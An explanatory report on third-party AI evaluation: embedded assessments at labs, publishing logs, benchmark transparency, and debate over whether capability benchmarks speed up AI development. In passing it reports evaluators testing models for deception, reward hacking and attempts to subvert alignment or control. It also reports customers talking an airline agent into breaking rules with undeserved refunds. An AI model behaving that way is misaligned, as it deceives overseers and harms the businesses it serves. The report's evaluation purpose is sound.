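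Two of the projects have very different arrangements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

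These projects focus more on safety than productivity, but the same access would let outsiders audit the model that judges success in a company's telemetry, without customers' files leaving the company. Grading 400 sessions at GDPval's speed would take about 730 hours, or 18 person-weeks, compared with about 27 person-weeks for METR's assessment at Anthropic.

A company that can end an evaluator's access at any time has some power over the evaluator, even without a veto. Few organisations can spare several people for months, so the same small group may check every developer. Clear disclosure of redactions helps readers judge the results. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore trust its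 published evidence more than that in the November assessment.

Outsiders who have no access can still ask the developer specific questions. While assessing GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the capability and monitoring results were not misleading. This is a weaker check because the company supplies the answers itself.

### Publishing logs, data and methods

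Kirgis and colleagues want developers and testers to release logs along with scores. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working in a command line, have begun to do so. Readers can use logs to find errors that make scores too high or too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, the source of many of METR's tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an overly strict scorer in CORE-Bench caused a 17% underestimate for Opus 4.5.

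Logs also contain information about quality that a score leaves out. On τ-Bench Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules, for instance by giving an undeserved refund.

A log of a successful run contains the task and a worked solution, which is what a developer would want for training. Kirgis and colleagues therefore suggest removing sensitive details and letting approved evaluators read the full logs under controlled access. Reading the logs is also expensive, and testers often have to use models as judges, which make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recognising a particular kind of behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task. That is plausible when the judge is looking for a refund that broke the rules, but less so for the Remote Labor Index, where the model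 judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did.

Logs can contain errors too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* examined 2,334 airline records from HAL, a public archive of agent runs. In 68% of them, the software had added the grader's replay of the correct actions to the list of the agent's actions. Anyone who counted the actions in that list would have credited agents with steps they never took. The paper recommends that leaderboards publish checks on the measuring software alongside the scores.

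Reporting standards address the simpler problem of testers leaving out facts they could safely publish. STREAM (2025) sets out what AI companies should disclose about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities so that readers can judge how rigorous the tests were. The 33 guidelines for randomised trials mentioned earlier do something similar for uplift studies. Agent benchmarks could also disclose more. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much they revealed about their methods. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None of the agent papers reported what the test cost to run, though this is easy to report and reveals nothing about the tasks. The audit was a small pilot, and its scoring scheme is untested.

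Testers can also publish more once secrecy matters less. GSM1k came with a promise to release its questions by a fixed date, and a company could likewise set a date for lifting each redaction. If Anthropic released its redacted evidence after a year, competitors would probably gain much less from it than they would today, and outside researchers could check whether METR had interpreted it correctly. That would help them decide how far to trust METR's next assessment, but it would come too late for anyone who has to act on this one.

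## Whether measuring consequential work speeds up AI development

Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence partly because it could help competitors make faster progress. Some safety researchers worry more broadly that good measurements of consequential tasks help every developer. Acceleration here means growth in AI capability that the measurement itself causes. Mechanize's founders would presumably welcome such acceleration, unlike people who want more time for safety research.

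### How a test could speed up progress

If a respected tester ranked models by how well they replace clinics' appointment systems, companies that had been competing on coding puzzles would have a reason to improve how their models handle disordered records and confused receptionists. Benchmarks may already have steered development in this way. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company. The agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, although the office tasks arguably require less professional skill. The researchers suspect this is partly because prominent coding benchmarks drew developers towards coding, and partly because public code gave them plenty to train on.

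The supply of public code alone might explain the difference. And if benchmarks did draw developers towards coding, they may only have moved effort from one skill to another. Such a shift speeds up AI as a whole mainly when the new target helps to build AI, as coding does.

Tests also give developers feedback. If a company tries ten ways of training an agent and only two of them help with week-long jobs, a test of short puzzles may not show which two, but a good test of long jobs would. The company could then stop using computing power on the other eight. On this argument, higher construct validity makes a test more useful to developers as well as to everyone else.

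Investors may respond to measurements too. A figure such as a time horizon is easy to put in a presentation, and if it attracts investment, developers can buy more chips and hire more researchers. But a disappointing result could just as well discourage investment.

### The case for measuring anyway

Supporters reply that developers already have internal tests, usage logs and staff who work with the models all day, so they learn little from a public benchmark, though a minister or a scientist in another field might learn a great deal. Developers that underestimate their own models may also protect them too weakly against theft, and a rule that applies above some level of capability is useless if nobody can measure that level. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* takes the view that, for most benchmarks, the benefits of agreement about capabilities and better governance outweigh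 the harm of speeding up AI development.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a benchmark brings very powerful AI *d* days closer, and has a probability *q* of prompting a precaution that gains *D* days for preparation. Counting only days, the benchmark is worth publishing if

*q* · *D* > *d*

If *d* is 3 and *D* is 180, *q* only has to exceed about 1.7%. These numbers are invented, but most of the dispute is about *d* and *q*. People who think developers already have enough tests believe *d* is close to zero, while people who think nobody will act on the results believe *q* is close to zero.

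A more contested argument is that slower progress later partly offsets early acceleration, because developers who make the easy improvements now will have fewer left to make. Say a benchmark speeds up progress by ten days this year and slows it by four days some years from now. The net loss is six days, but the later days may be worth more, because researchers will have more powerful systems to study and governments will probably take the subject more seriously. The four days gained would make up for the ten lost if each were worth 2.5 earlier days. Nobody has measured these quantities, and early investment could instead speed up later progress too.

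### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra expected the work she was about to fund in 2023 to shorten the time until superhuman AI, but she thought the benefits outweighed that harm. However, when many funders consider the same risky project, the most optimistic one may go ahead even though most informed people would object, which is known as the unilateralist's curse. She therefore sent 47 people a short survey before she launched the call for benchmarks and its companion.

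All of them were fairly senior and had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Cotra picked people she expected to have views of their own. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its pessimism about AI. She also invited respondents to suggest anyone she had missed.

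Of the 30 people who replied, 11 considered the project positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less favourable, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

Even if all 17 people who did not answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people asked, or 53%, would still have been in favour. The choice of people matters more, because Cotra drew up the list herself. Her email also told respondents what she had concluded, and she worked for one of the largest funders in their field. The survey is good evidence that she was not going against the people she consulted, but much weaker evidence that the benchmarks would do more good than harm, since the respondents could only guess at that.

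In the published answers, two respondents explained what could go wrong. Nate Soares of MIRI, who answered "no idea", agreed that people probably need to be able to see what AI systems can do. But he feared that evaluations would give false reassurance, and he saw no workable plan for what to do when one revealed a danger. He would rather have seen people work on hard limits straight away. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much development of advanced agents the grants would fund or encourage. He would have objected to a $5 million training run on a wide range of games, but runs costing less than about $1 million seemed acceptable to him.

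### Where the $25 million went

Open Philanthropy excluded projects mainly meant to build better agents from its call for benchmarks, but accepted that some grantees would improve agents along the way. Critics on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, objected that at least two grants had gone to professors who develop agents. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who helped create the coding agent SWE-agent. Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for Graham Neubig's benchmark of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work. Neubig co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, another coding agent.

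Together these grants made up about 6% of the $25 million. The largest other grant described here was $2,937,000 from Open Philanthropy to Stanford University for a cybersecurity benchmark. The Center for Open Science got $1.7 million to test how well models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research, according to Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* records $1,052,500 for tests of how far agents can speed up AI research itself.

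Some overlap between building agents and testing them is hard to avoid. A tester who connects a good model to a clumsy agent program will underestimate the model, and people who build agents are best able to prevent this. Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau said at the webinar for applicants that he expected grantees to put some effort into building a capable agent but most of their effort into measurement. A grant for a benchmark might free up money for the rest of a professor's work, or it might take up time the professor would otherwise have spent on agents.

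One result fits Nadeau's expectation well. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) contains 619 problems from 17 JavaScript projects, with images such as screenshots of a bug. It acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, among others. The researchers built two new versions of SWE-agent for it, one of which could view websites. Neither did clearly better than the original, and no system solved more than 12.2% of the problems.

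### What developers did with the results

*SWE-smith* (2025) is harder to defend as measurement, because its stated aim was to provide data and infrastructure for training coding agents on a large scale. Its researchers, who include members of the SWE-agent team, used language models and simple programs to put bugs into working code. This produced 50,000 repair tasks from 128 projects at a fraction of the previous cost. They then trained an open model on successful repairs, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. They thank Open Philanthropy and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding, without naming a particular grant.

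Other developers have trained models on SWE-smith tasks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on about 6,000 of them. The developers ran their small Qwen model four times on each candidate task and removed those it solved every time, because a model learns little from tasks it always passes. *SWE-Master* (2026) lists SWE-smith as one of its four sources of training tasks. NVIDIA used OpenHands and SWE-agent to generate training examples for its model *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), but took the underlying problems from other collections. Nothing shows that Open Philanthropy's grants paid for either agent.

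SWE-smith's researchers also introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs in nine programming languages. Developers have used it to track and advertise their progress. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's score rose from about 32% to a peak of 42% during reinforcement learning. The opening chart of the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which compares the new model with other open ones, includes the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published at the model's launch, reports 87.3% on the multilingual test, up from 77.8% for Opus 4.6, and 59% on the multimodal one, up from 27.1%.

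Developers used the results of this funding as training data, as feedback and in publicity, but they had alternatives for each use. *SWE-Master* drew on three other collections of tasks. Qwen's developers built their own training environments, and their opening chart includes four other benchmarks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* depended most on SWE-smith, which supplied all of its coding tasks, but its developers could probably have used one of the other collections. The funding may have saved such projects some months of work. It probably did little for the largest companies, which can pay for their own tasks.

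In a second call in 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that the British and American AI safety institutes had also used benchmarks from the first round to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. These included Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills for biology research. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this kind of use, but it does not show that any result changed a release decision.

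### Whether anyone acts on a result

Guthmann (2026) reopened the question in a February EA Forum post, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* ("EV" is expected value). He suggested that benchmarks improve forecasts, help people decide which defences to build, and supply the verification methods an international treaty would need. But he also noted that they could speed up development, and he questioned whether China and the United States want to coordinate and whether a score could create political pressure. He was unsure whether benchmarks raise or lower investment.

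Michael Dickens replied that faster development was by far the biggest downside, because visible progress attracts investors and tests help companies learn how to build stronger systems. He also doubted the benefits, pointing out that Anthropic and OpenAI had released models that they thought might have crossed thresholds for serious danger. Nick Laing thought benchmarking was probably harmful unless it led to a slowdown or a change of policy, and he expected that only an obvious jump in capability or an accident affecting the public would cause either one.

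Their examples show that a worrying result often fails to stop a release. They provide less evidence about smaller responses, such as stronger safeguards or a release limited to selected customers, which can still be worthwhile. Three people in a forum thread are also not comparable with Cotra's 30 respondents, so the debate does not show that opinion has turned against benchmarks.

A similar exchange followed the announcement of the second call, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. A critic argued that no one could base a decision on tests like Cybench and that companies' safety frameworks were mostly for show. The funder's representative answered that companies were not the main audience. He wrote that the tests were imperfect but useful evidence about cyberattacks and automated research, and that people were already using them in proposals for regulation.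 He added that the tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host told Cotra that METR's work on autonomous capabilities had become very influential and widely read in policy circles. This is weak evidence, because the host was complimenting a guest who worked at METR. Policymakers may also read a report without changing any policy because of it.

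### Questions for a funder

A funder cannot observe *d* or *q* in advance, but it can ask applicants four questions relevant to them. The table applies these questions to TheAgentCompany, which came out of the Carnegie Mellon grant, and to METR's November 2026 pilot, in which people used one of two Anthropic models to speed up a training script.

| Question | TheAgentCompany | METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|
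| Who learns what? | Developers learn where agents fail at office work, and outsiders learn how far such work is from automation | Developers and outsiders both learn how much a newer model speeds up one research task |
| What could developers train on? | All 175 tasks and their scorers | Similar scripts, which are easy to make, and recordings of the sessions if METR released them |
| What does the tester publish? | The code, data, simulated company and results | A research note on the results |
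| What decision would change? | No specific one | A limit on automated AI research, if a government or company adopted one |

TheAgentCompany gives developers more to work with. Xu and colleagues spent about 3,000 person-hours on it, or 17 per task, and anyone can now reuse their simulated company, including its file storage, chat system and artificial coworkers. They also describe failures that a developer could try to fix. For example, one agent couldn't find the right person to ask, so it gave another user that person's name.

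The scoring also makes the benchmark useful for training. If *F* is 1 when an agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, its score is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*

An agent that earns three of four points gets a score of 37.5%. Partial credit, which the 2023 call suggested, also helps reinforcement learning, because a model that never finishes a task would get no reward under pass-or-fail scoring and would have nothing to learn from.

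A funder could therefore ask for the results and a few sample tasks, and have the tester keep the rest private. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call went partway, asking applicants to hold back a representative set of tests. The drawback is that outsiders could not rerun everything, as they can with TheAgentCompany. To give companies less reason to compete, the tester could also publish how many models completed each task without naming them. METR did something similar in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals.

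TheAgentCompany's case is weakest on which decision its results would inform. Xu and colleagues hope to inform businesses and economic policy, but they warn against using the benchmark to judge whether AI could automate a whole job, and they could not afford to test human professionals for comparison. A funder could reasonably have asked them which policy would depend on the score.

METR's pilot, by contrast, gives developers little to train on, but a finding that people work 1.8 times as fast with the newer model is more attractive to investors than most benchmark scores. The pilot also has a clearer connection to a decision. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes that the United States identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives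 to move resources away from that research. An uplift trial could help show when a threshold had been crossed, though one script is far too narrow a basis for such a rule. A funder considering a larger trial could ask officials beforehand what result would change their minds. Some would predict their own reactions badly, but if none could name any result, *q* would probably be small.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

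AI systems would have improved after 2023 without any new benchmarks, so rising scores are not evidence that measurement sped up development. An unusually good score on one test is not evidence of this either. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. Whatever caused the difference, it does not show what Anthropic would have achieved if SWE-bench Pro had never existed.

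A funder could get better evidence by releasing benchmarks at random. Suppose it has paid for 20 sets of tasks from different kinds of work. It publishes ten of them, chosen by lot, and keeps the other ten secret for a year. If average scores rise from 30% to 60% on the published sets and from 30% to 50% on the secret ones, publication added

(60 − 30) − (50 − 30) = 10 points

Some of those ten points may come from leaked answers or from practice that helps only on the test. The tester would therefore also need to test models on new jobs from all 20 kinds of work and check whether they had improved more on those from the published half. The comparison would still miss part of the effect, because anything that speeds up progress on all kinds of work raises scores in both halves equally.

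To measure the effect of training data, a developer could train the same model twice with the same computing power, once with SWE-smith and once with an equal amount of data from other collections, and then test both versions on unrelated software work. If they did equally well, SWE-smith would have saved the developer at most the effort of finding other data. The effect of benchmark feedback is harder to study from outside a company, but evaluators working inside one could search its records for training decisions that depended on a public benchmark and ask staff which internal test they would have used instead.

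The effect on investment is the hardest to isolate, because a company usually announces a new model and its scores on the same day. Corrections can help separate the two, because they change the scores but not the models. For example, METR fixed a mistake that had inflated some recent time horizons by up to a quarter. If investors respond to the time horizon and not just to the models, the share prices of AI companies should have fallen slightly relative to the market after the correction. But those prices move a good deal on ordinary days, so a study would need many such corrections to detect a modest effect.
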